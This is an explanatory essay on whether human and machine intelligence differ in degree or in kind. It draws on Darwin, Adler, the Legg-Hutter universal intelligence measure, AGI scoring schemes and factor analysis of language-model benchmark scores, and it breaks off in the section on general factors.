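# Do human and machine intelligence lie on one continuum?

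## What does it mean for two minds to differ in degree or in kind?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of computers for tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, proving a theorem or writing a program. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how the intelligence of AI systems relates to human intelligence. Some hold that people and machines have the same kind of intelligence in different amounts, so both lie on one continuum. Others hold that people have something machines lack, or that machines produce similar results by doing something else altogether. Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from an older, similar dispute about people and animals.

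Many of the answers address different questions because people use the same words for different things. In TIME, the biologist Michael Levin compares minds to the electromagnetic spectrum. Before physicists had a single theory, people took light, magnetism and lightning for separate phenomena, and he thinks they now make the same mistake about minds, recognising only those that operate at their own scale. The philosopher Carol Cleland, in the same article, ties the word "mind" to consciousness. The two views need not contradict each other, because problem-solving could lie on a spectrum even if there is a sharp line at consciousness. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) finds it "increasingly difficult to consider humans uniquely intelligent", while noting that chatbots still have limits in perceptual and social awareness. This is compatible with the view that chatbots reach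 their answers in a completely different way from humans.

### Degree, kind and threshold

Two things differ in degree when they have the same property in different amounts, as a long runway differs from a short one. They differ in kind when one has a property that the other lacks, as animals with backbones differ from animals without. Both examples come from the American philosopher Mortimer Adler. In *Intellect* (2020), a posthumous reprint, he adds that one such property is enough for a difference in kind, and that things that differ in kind can also differ in degree. A trout and a beetle differ in kind because only the trout has a backbone, and in degree because their weights differ.

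Charles Darwin gave the best-known statement of the degree view in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he wrote that the mental difference between people and the higher animals, "great as it is, is certainly one of degree and not ...". He called the difference immense and granted that an ape could not make a stone tool or solve a mathematical problem. But he argued that memory, attention, curiosity, imitation and reason all appear in animals, some in early form and others well developed. He suggested that powers that seem uniquely human, such as abstraction and self-consciousness, might be by-products of other advanced faculties, which in turn came mainly from the long use of a highly developed language. On this view, a mind could gain a power that looks new without gaining a new basic faculty. Whether this is enough to explain human evolution is still disputed.

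Common descent supported Darwin's claim that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind, because apes and people inherited their faculties from the same ancestors. Computer programs don't share that ancestry, so anyone who extends the claim to machines needs separate evidence that machines and people have the same faculties.

In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), Adler separated two very different situations that the word "kind" covers. He called a difference in kind superficial when an underlying difference in degree explains it. People can walk on ice, swim in liquid water and inhale water vapour, for example, but the three states differ only in how the same molecules move. Economos (1968), in the RAND Corporation paper *Identity and "The Difference"*, put the idea in symbols, roughly as follows. Let P be a property that comes in amounts, such as molecular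 motion, and let N be a critical value of it. If P(x) > N and P(y) < N, and if this explains why x has some further property Q while y lacks it, then x and y differ in kind only superficially. A plainer name for this is "threshold difference".

A threshold, by contrast, cannot explain a radical difference in kind. Some amount of P may still be necessary for Q, but something else must also be present. Adler also allowed for differences in degree that look like differences in kind only because the intermediate cases are missing. If every animal between the mouse and the elephant in size died out, the two would still differ in size only by degree.

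Adler believed that conceptual thought makes people radically different from animals. Conceptual thought is the capacity to understand what a kind of thing is like even when no example is in view or ever could be, and he argued that it could not be explained without an immaterial factor. He admitted that he could not name any other radical difference in nature without expecting someone to find an underlying difference in degree, so the human mind would be "the one and only breach in the continuity of nature".

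He also thought the answer mattered a great deal. In the lecture *The difference it makes* (1966), he argued that people owe a special respect to persons and not to things, and that the difference between persons and things must be one of kind. If it were only one of degree, he said, people of superior ability could treat their inferiors as people now treat animals. Others justify the special treatment of human beings in other ways, such as by species membership. He dismissed these justifications as ad hoc because an enslaver could make up one just as good.

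The scheme has weaknesses that matter more when it is applied to machines. Economos pointed out that a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one, and that, taken literally, the definition makes every object differ radically from every other, if only because each occupies its own place. The definition therefore needs to restrict which properties count. Trivial differences in kind between people and AI systems are just as easy to find. For example, people have kidneys and computers do not. The claim that people and AI systems differ in kind is worth arguing about only when someone names the property and explains how it relates to intelligence.

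Differences of design also fit the scheme badly. A pocket calculator cannot play chess. Making it faster at arithmetic would not change that, but running a different program on hardware able to store it would. The lack is therefore not obviously a threshold difference, yet nobody would call it a break in the continuity of nature. A radical difference in Adler's sense does not strictly require a soul, either. Someone who thinks that intelligence needs a living body also believes that machines lack an ingredient, not just a sufficient amount of something they already have.

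### Four claims that share a name

When people assert that human and machine intelligence lie on one continuum, they may mean any of four things.

- There is a single ranking. All intelligent beings can stand, at least roughly, in one line from less to more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model. They find it in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes machines climbing from below a human baseline, past it, and on to superintelligence.
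- People and machines share their abilities, and each ability comes in degrees. This gives every being an ability profile, a list of separate scores for such things as memory, planning and language. It does not by itself give anyone a total.
- People and machines share their inner workings. A machine reaches its results by the same sort of process as a person, only on a larger or smaller scale.
- People and machines have the same limits in principle. Given enough time and memory, whatever one can work out, the other can too.

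The claim about limits draws on a 1936 result by the British mathematician Alan Turing. He showed that one machine can do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of that machine. This property is called universality. The physicist David Deutsch uses the word in a stronger sense, to mean the ability to create any explanation.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept some of the four and reject the rest. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments through the use of information. Even a very simple system has a little of this capacity, so they think systems differ by degree along many continua. But they deny that these continua can be combined into a single ranking, because nobody can weigh all the possible goals and environments against one another without being arbitrary. A chess program cannot find its way to city hall and a self-driving car cannot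 make a valid chess move, so which is more intelligent depends on what the person asking values. They also expect AI systems to work by methods alien to human thought.

Outside AI, it is fairly common for two things to have similar abilities but work differently. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve in response to sound, as the inner ear does, but has none of the same parts. The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025) uses this example to argue that intelligence is a matter of function, regardless of what carries it out. He also sees similarities between artificial and biological neural networks, but his argument does not depend on them.

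According to Agüera y Arcas, Deutsch holds that brains compute, and that the human brain evolved a universal capacity for reasoning which nobody yet understands well enough to program. On this view, a machine could in principle have the same limits as a person, but existing machines lack that universal capacity. Agüera y Arcas replied that this position would become hard to hold once AI was plainly contributing to human knowledge, and in 2025 he thought that point was close.

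Universality in Turing's sense is also easy to achieve. A 1980s home computer would have it if given unlimited memory, yet no program of the time could have made that computer hold a decent conversation. Machines with the same limits in principle can differ enormously in practice, so an argument from equal limits to similar abilities must also account for the programs the machines run.

### How a language model works

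In most of the present argument, the machines are large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A large language model is a neural network, a program made of many simple arithmetic units joined in layers, which its developers train to predict text. They first split a very large body of text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, billions of numbers or more, which start at random values.

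Training adjusts the network's weights. If the network gave probability p to the token that came next, the training program records a penalty of −ln p (the natural logarithm with its sign reversed), which is about 0.11 if p was 0.9 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts well, which takes more than grammar. For example, having some way of getting the right answer helps the network give a high probability to the last line of a worked sum.

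Developers usually train the network further. They show it examples of instructions with good responses, and they let it attempt problems whose answers a program can check, changing the weights to make successful attempts more likely. After that, the weights normally stay fixed, and conversations with users do not change them.

In use, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and computes the next token from the longer text. The context window is the amount of text the model can consider at once, which in recent systems is hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. The weights and the text in the window determine the next token, apart from some randomness in how each token is picked.

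Step-by-step reasoning helps language models because each token gets a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a model that must answer immediately can do little computation first. Developers therefore train models to generate intermediate text before the answer. Each step goes into the context window, where later steps can build on it, much as a person doing long division builds on figures already on the page. The written steps may not faithfully reflect the model's underlying computation.

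An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. The model writes a command, a surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the context window, and the model uses that result to write the next command. A bare model and an agent built on it have the same weights but may differ widely in what they can do, as a mathematician does with and without pencil and paper. Anyone comparing "the machine" with "a person" therefore has to decide which tools each side gets.

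### Ability, mechanism and experience

Suppose a user asks a model to multiply two four-digit numbers and it gives the right product. Testing it on a few hundred more problems would go a long way towards showing whether it has the ability to multiply in general, but correct answers alone would not reveal the mechanism it uses. The network might carry digits as a schoolchild does, or combine several estimates in a way nobody would teach, or the surrounding program might have called a calculator. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to look inside the system or study the pattern of its mistakes.

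Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw the same distinction. They call an intelligence outwardly familiar if it acts as people do on tasks that need intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same underlying mechanisms. Turing's imitation game tests only for outward familiarity, because the interrogator tries to tell a hidden person from a hidden machine by exchanging typed messages with both.

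Whether any experience accompanies the multiplication is a further question. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* uses the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition, that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, and treats consciousness as not primarily a matter of what a system does. Agüera y Arcas disagrees and regards consciousness as a function too. Separating ability, mechanism and experience is still useful, because a test score is direct evidence about ability, less direct evidence about mechanism, and evidence about experience only given a theory like his.

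In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (2007), the text of an August 1967 lecture, Adler did not separate ability from mechanism in the one test he thought could settle his question. If a machine could converse so flexibly that Turing's interrogator could do no better than guess, then matter could think conceptually, and people would differ only superficially from the rest of nature. If machines repeatedly failed this test, a radical difference would become more probable. Adler expected an answer within 50 to 150 years. Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes David Danks and his co-authors as saying that the machines Turing envisioned have arrived, "in a form both more alien and more human than anyone imagined".

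Anyone who accepts Adler's premises has to give up the idea of a radical difference between humans and machines. A sceptic can still deny that conversation requires concepts, and maintain that the machine produces its talk in some other way. Adler could not consistently make this reply, because he had already said in *Man and machine* (1966) that a dolphin with the power of propositional speech, the making of statements in sentences, would also have the power of conceptual thought.

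## Can humans and machines be ranked on one scale of intelligence?

Much writing about the future of AI assumes the linear model, which ranks people and machines on a single scale. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that the best AI of the time was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He also described a stage beyond human level at which one machine would match all of humanity combined. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a similar account in 2005. He used "narrow AI" for systems that perform one function as well as people do or better, and expected their range to broaden until they were as flexible as people. On this view, a chess program ranks below its human opponent even when it wins, because it can do little else.

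Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who quote both writers, point out that the linear model concerns how intelligences are ranked, not how fast they progress. A forecaster who predicts that intelligence will rise faster and faster still needs a single scale to measure it on.

A scale can rank things without measuring how much they differ. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Topaz, corundum and diamond hold its top three places, one step apart, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, while diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. The online publication Notes from the Circus uses this example to argue that IQ scores also give only an order, so a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. Some forecasts do assume that intelligence can be measured in amounts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence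 "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which makes sense only if equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. The linear model needs only an order, so it is easier to defend than a claim about amounts. If there is no order, there are no amounts either.

A lot therefore depends on Bostrom's phrase "any reasonable metric". If all reasonable metrics rank people and machines in the same order, it hardly matters which one we use. Otherwise, someone has to choose between them.

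### A measure that leaves people out

In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a metric that does not mention human beings at all. They had collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and tried to distil them into one formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which here means any rule for choosing the next action from everything observed so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
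- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces μ on some chosen computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.
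- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

An agent scores well if it earns a lot of reward in many environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they aimed to define intelligence, and a definition can be correct even if nobody can compute the value it defines.

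The choice of reference machine is a worse problem. Suppose there are only two environments, one that rewards an agent for pressing a left-hand button and one that rewards it for pressing a right-hand button. Agent L always presses left and agent R always presses right. On one reference machine, the left-button environment has a 3-bit program and the right-button environment has a 10-bit program. L then scores 2^(−3), or 0.125, and R scores 2^(−10), or about 0.001. A different reference machine could swap the lengths and put R ahead of L by the same margin.

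An agent that tried each button and stuck with whichever gave a reward would do fairly well on both machines, but Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a good learner can score badly on other reference machines. Their argument, roughly, uses an environment that gives the full reward to an agent that does nothing, and gives no reward ever again once the agent acts. They then modify a reference machine so that this environment has a one-bit program and every other environment needs a program 100 bits longer than before. The modified machine can still run any program, so it is a valid reference machine, but this one environment now has nearly all the weight in the score. As a result, an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum, and an agent that begins by exploring scores almost zero.

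The same trick works for any behaviour a computer could carry out. It can also make AIXI, the theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be the best possible under the measure, rank near the bottom. Notes from the Circus quotes Leike and Hutter describing their results as "entirely negative" and this kind of intelligence as "entirely subjective".

A partial defence is that, for any two reference machines, program lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them. That number eventually stops mattering when the task is to compress ever longer files. But the shortest programs get most of the weight in Legg and Hutter's sum, and for them a difference of 100 bits is enormous. A defender could also rule out rigged machines and insist on a simple one. That would be sensible in practice, but judging which machine is simplest requires a standard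 of simplicity, which the reference machine was supposed to provide.

### The case against any single score

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar objection to more practical scores. They imagine researchers dividing all thinking into types of task, weighting each type by importance, testing a system on every type and combining the results. The combining rule could even be sophisticated enough to give a low total to any system that is very bad at something important. The system might score 3.56, but another, about equally plausible set of choices would give a very different score, and nothing about intelligence itself would favour either one.

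They also think the human reference point is vague and keeps moving. Mastery of chess seemed like a peak of intellect until machines achieved it. They see no principled reason to take people as the standard at all. Apes presumably have general intelligence even though they are bad at spelling. People learn language easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, hold very little in working memory and cannot sense electric fields in water. Most human plans would fail at once in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Calling a self-driving car unintelligent because it cannot play chess may be as unfair as judging people by how well they swim compared with dolphins.

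Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a single capacity behind all the others that would make these choices unnecessary. They see no reason to treat locating objects by sight in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle as parts of one thing, though both take a great deal of sophisticated processing. Language models already beat the human average on some IQ tests, but few people conclude that the models have reached human level overall.

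The objection that a scale is human-centred is less serious than the objection that it is arbitrary. A consumer price index is human-centred too, since statisticians weight bread and rent by how much households spend on them, and it is useful because it has a stated purpose. A score for how well a system could do an accountant's job could be just as legitimate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept that, because they hold that intelligence is always relative to some range of goals and environments. Their argument counts against a ranking that is supposed to hold regardless of purpose.

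The philosopher Tim Crane goes further, arguing in an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, because to call something intelligent is to evaluate it. People can think or act intelligently or unintelligently, much as they can act morally or immorally, and what counts as intelligent depends on the context. In his view, someone poor at logic may have sharp insight into other people, and restricting the word to what IQ tests measure is just a stipulation. He concludes that no scale could run from a bacterium at the bottom to the philosopher David Chalmers at the top, and that Bostrom's superintelligence does not exist as a category either.

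Evaluative concepts can support rankings, so Crane's conclusion does not follow just from the fact that intelligence is evaluative. "Good at chess" is evaluative, yet chess ratings predict who will beat whom, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. The threat to a general ranking comes from Crane's claim that standards change with the context, which brings him close to Chilson and Schwitzgebel. He also accepts that there are real questions about what people's cognitive capacities are, so his objection could still allow separate scales for separate capacities, even if he would not want to call them scales of intelligence.

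### When the weights matter

The choice of weights can determine whether a human or a machine ranks higher. Suppose a human scores 6, 6 and 6 on three abilities and a machine scores 10, 9 and 1. With equal weights, the machine is ahead by 20 to 18. If the third ability counts double, the human is ahead by 24 to 21. The order changes when the third weight passes 1.4 times each of the others.

Adding the scores is also a choice, and someone who thinks a serious weakness in one area makes strengths elsewhere less valuable might instead use the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. The human then gets 6 and the machine about 4.5, so the human ranks higher even with equal weights.

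But some rankings don't depend on how the abilities are weighted. If the machine scored 7 on the third ability instead of 1, its scores would be 10, 9 and 7, and it would beat the human on all three. It would then rank higher under any positive weights, because each of its scores would add more to the sum than the human's. The same is true of any other rule under which a higher score in one ability never lowers the total and higher scores in all of them raise it. So we can rank one being above another if it is better at everything, without deciding how much each ability matters.

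This preserves much of Bostrom's idea. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which means it is superior in almost everything. Suppose that a machine is 4 points ahead on 99 abilities and 5 points behind on one. A weighted sum would put the human ahead only if that one ability counted more than 79 times as much as each of the others. Some purpose might justify that weighting, but nobody would call the result a general ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply instead that as long as machines are built differently from people, each will probably keep some strengths that the other lacks, and that a machine with a mixed profile is much more likely than one that is better at almost everything.

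Correlation between abilities also makes the weights matter less. Suppose ten abilities have the same spread of scores and every pair correlates at ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If one examiner averages five of the abilities and another averages the other five, their results correlate at 5ρ/(1 + 4ρ). When ρ is 0.5, that correlation is 0.83, so the examiners would rank people in much the same order even though they measure none of the same abilities. When ρ is 0.1, it is only 0.36, and they would often disagree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel include this condition in their own argument, saying that a single scale throws away a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak.

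People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and the general factor summarises this correlation. But a correlation measured in people may not hold for machines, so a machine that is good at one thing won't necessarily be good at others. The machine that scores 10, 9 and 1 is possible, even though those scores would be unusual for a person.

### Measuring profiles

The alternative to a single score is to report the ability profile itself. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed method for doing this with language models. It first rates what each of 16,108 test questions demands on 18 scales. The questions cover 63 tasks from 20 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Eleven of the scales cover general capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension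 and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, record how unfamiliar a question is and how long it takes, since either can make a question harder without requiring more of any ability.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three sample questions for every level. A well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each step up is meant to reduce the share of people who could answer correctly to about a tenth of the share at the level below, although Zhou and colleagues call this a rule of thumb and leave proper calibration to future work.

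A language model, GPT-4o, made the ratings, nearly 290,000 in all. As a check, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 by hand and discussed the cases where they differed widely. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 generally counts as good.

The team then gave the questions to 15 language models. To find a model's ability on one scale, they group the questions by level on that scale, leaving out any question that demands more on another scale. They fit a falling curve to the share of correct answers at each level, and the ability is essentially the level at which the model has an even chance of answering correctly. Unlike an ordinary test average, this measure depends little on the mix of questions. In the 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an average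 of 62% on the questions used. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

It also explains some results that look contradictory. One small reasoning model got 90.5% on GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems, and 13.3% on the hard section of OlymMATH, which contains olympiad problems. Both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. The model's reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions demanded no more than 2 in the school set and around 4 or 5 in the olympiad set.

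Predicting new results is a stricter test. For each language model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer correctly. They then paired questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, and measured how often the program gave the higher probability to the question the model got right. Guessing would score 50%, as would predicting from the model's overall average alone. The program scored 84% on questions like those in its training, 81% on new kinds of task and 75% on new benchmarks. A much larger program that used the full text of each question did equally well on questions like those in its training but scored only 69% on new benchmarks.

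These figures show that the 18 scales capture something general about what makes questions hard for language models. They are less direct evidence for the ability profiles, because the program used the ratings of the questions, not the profiles. The study used only text questions, few of them at the highest levels. Its most accurate model was OpenAI's o1, which far stronger models have since replaced. The study also tested no people. Its levels refer to the share of people who could answer a question, but comparing a person with a machine would require a human profile on the same questions.

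### A human standard for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses people as the standard, counting a system as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. The paper adapts the human tests to machines in ten broad domains, each worth 10 points out of 100. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for finding the rule behind a pattern, 2 for deduction, 2 for understanding other minds, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to feedback.

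| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores date from October 2025 and don't cover models released since. They are relevant here mainly because they vary so much between abilities. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

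The total depends on several decisions that do not follow from the psychological theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to a list of sixteen human abilities, from which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones to measure minds and not bodies. Including those six with equal weight would have lowered the score of any model without a body. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues more generally that the theory has an independent origin, but the adaptation of the tests and the weighting are later, discretionary choices that need to be disclosed.

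How the domain scores are combined matters even more. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets high ability in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. He recalculates the totals with a family of averages that penalise unevenness more and more heavily. He puts GPT-5 at 58% on the ordinary average, 16% on the geometric mean and 24% on an index that averages over the whole family. For GPT-4, the corresponding figures are 27%, 0% and 7%.

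The 16% also depends heavily on how Fourati handles a zero. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. Making that number a thousand times larger would double the result to about 32%, since the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. Fourati has a good reason for penalising weak spots, and Hendrycks and colleagues share it. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely impaired by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile of scores alongside the total. Still, almost the same ten numbers can put GPT-5 at 57%, 24% or 16% of human level, depending on how they are combined.

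GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. By the same reasoning, an adult with full marks ranks above GPT-5, but that result depends partly on how the test is scored. Each domain is capped at 10 points, so a machine gets no credit for being better than a well-educated adult, although Hendrycks and colleagues describe current AI as far smarter than such people at some specific tasks. Without the cap, GPT-5 could be ahead in some domains while remaining far behind in memory storage, and its rank relative to a person would again depend on the weights.

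## Do machine abilities rise together as human abilities do?

A single score for intelligence is easiest to defend when the abilities it combines rise and fall together. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that human abilities do, even when the tests seem to have little in common, and later psychologists found the same pattern in many other populations. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human ability tests at 0.45 to 0.50. With a correlation of that size, many people are still good with words and bad with maps, but fewer than if the two abilities were unrelated.

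### How factor analysis finds g

Spearman supposed that every test score has two parts. One comes from a general ability, g, which all the tests share, and the other is specific to the test. In modern notation:

x_i = λ_i g + e_i

Here x_i is how far someone scores above or below average on test i, and e_i is everything specific to that test, including luck. The test's loading, λ_i, measures how strongly the test depends on g. If g is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would correlate at 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56.

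Factor analysis calculates the loadings from the correlations. With three tests, the square of the first loading is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56, or 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. With more tests, the loadings rarely fit every correlation exactly, so a program looks for the closest fit. A squared loading is the share of the variation in one test that the general factor accounts for. In this example, the squares are 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, which average about 65%. In human studies, the average is usually 40% to 50%.

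Some research on AI uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. This total, called the first principal component, gives higher percentages because it also includes some of the variation specific to each test. If five tests all correlate at 0.5, the general factor accounts for 50% of the variation and the first principal component for 60%. Even if the five tests were unrelated, the first component would account for 20%.

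Neither calculation shows that anything in the mind corresponds to g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a single capacity that causes it. Spearman believed there was such a capacity and called it mental energy. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise without one, because different tests draw on overlapping samples of many small processes. Suppose a mind has 100 unrelated processes and each test uses 60 of them at random. Two tests will share about 36, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. All the tests then correlate positively, although no process is general. The correlations could also arise because abilities help each other develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

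Choosing between these explanations requires evidence beyond the correlations. Federiakin (2025) writes in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that test developers in psychology now aim to show that the trait they want to measure causes the scores. Federiakin thinks only a handful of AI benchmarks even define what they measure as clearly as psychological tests do.

### The general factor in language models

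Ilić and Gignac applied the same analysis to 591 language models, treating each model as a test-taker. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than in people. They had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one but found only one, a mixture of knowledge and reading.

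Some of the extra strength probably comes from the choice of tests. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and nine came from a single bank of exam questions. Luck also affects scores less on long tests, and a machine can sit a test of 10,000 questions. Ilić and Gignac checked both points. Among their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, and in people it is 0.55 to 0.60 even when all the tests are verbal. So the pattern in these models was at least as strong as the human one. The models were early and mostly small, but newer data give a similar result. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks.

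Krakauer reports that the first component explains 90% of the variation in scores, but this comes from a principal component analysis of only 19 models and five benchmarks. The figure is lower when the benchmarks are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers computer use, video and games as well as exam questions. The first component in its analysis explains about half the variation, and every benchmark counts positively towards it. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on it tend to be good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five that score highest are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

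These percentages depend on which tests, test-takers and method the researcher chooses, so they are not enough on their own to rank different generations of models, or models and people, by how general their intelligence is.

### Why would the scores rise together?

The most obvious explanation for correlations between machine abilities is that newer models are better at nearly everything. A 2025 model will beat a 2019 one on almost any test, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show strong correlations even if the abilities are otherwise unrelated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures.

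Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. A straight line is a crude correction, because scores level off as they approach 100%. But Krakauer also got 77% from seven models released within about six months of each other in 2024, so differences in age can have had little effect on that result. Release dates therefore explain part of the general factor, but probably not most of it.

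Size has a similar effect, since a network with more weights tends to do better on many tests at once. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, calls the dominant factor in earlier studies largely a stand-in for size. Adjusting for the number of weights lowered the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still about as high as the correlation in people.

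Kearns also reports that the dominant factor splits into two large ones in a statistical model that accounts for size. This is weaker evidence, because the model also rescales the scores, stretching the differences near 0% and 100%. The factor splits in almost the same way when the scores are rescaled but size is left out. The number of factors a researcher finds can therefore depend on the scale used for the scores.

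Even when models are the same age and size, their developers train them on much the same internet text and measure them against the same benchmarks. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at unrelated tasks, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. A school that adds teaching hours in every subject will raise its pupils' marks in both history and chemistry, even if neither subject helps with the other.

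Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and the resulting models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training material is also evidence for it, although a developer might buy such material and still find that it improves every skill. A good test would check whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. Outsiders rarely know what the training included, so they cannot easily identify such a skill.

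### Did the general factor weaken?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked and then declined as developers began to specialise. On four benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming), the first component accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. The share fell to 80% among seven models from the next six months and 64% among four released later, after the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering.

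We can learn very little from the last figure. Four models can yield at most three components, so the largest must account for at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated, and by chance it will usually account for well over a third. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a significance test, and that no test confirmed a second component in any of the larger groups.

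A ceiling effect could also explain the fall from 92% to 80%. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink and luck accounts for more of the remaining spread, which lowers the correlations. Krakauer describes this effect but does not rule it out as a cause.

Krakauer also suggests that progress in one ability comes at the expense of another. When he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24. This is not evidence of a trade-off, because removing the component would produce nearly the same average in any case. All five benchmarks have almost equal weight in the component, so removing it leaves each model's scores measured against that model's own average. A model that scores above its own average on some tests must score below it on others, and with five tests, this alone makes the remaining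 correlations average about −1/4. They may still reflect real groupings, such as the one Krakauer finds between competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

### A factor among models is not a scale for people

Suppose three models score 20, 60 and 100 in mathematics and 10, 30 and 50 on visual puzzles. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one number is enough to rank the models on both tests. A person who scores 30 in mathematics and 95 on the puzzles would rank between the weakest two models in mathematics but far above all three on the puzzles, so no single number could rank her against the models on both tests.

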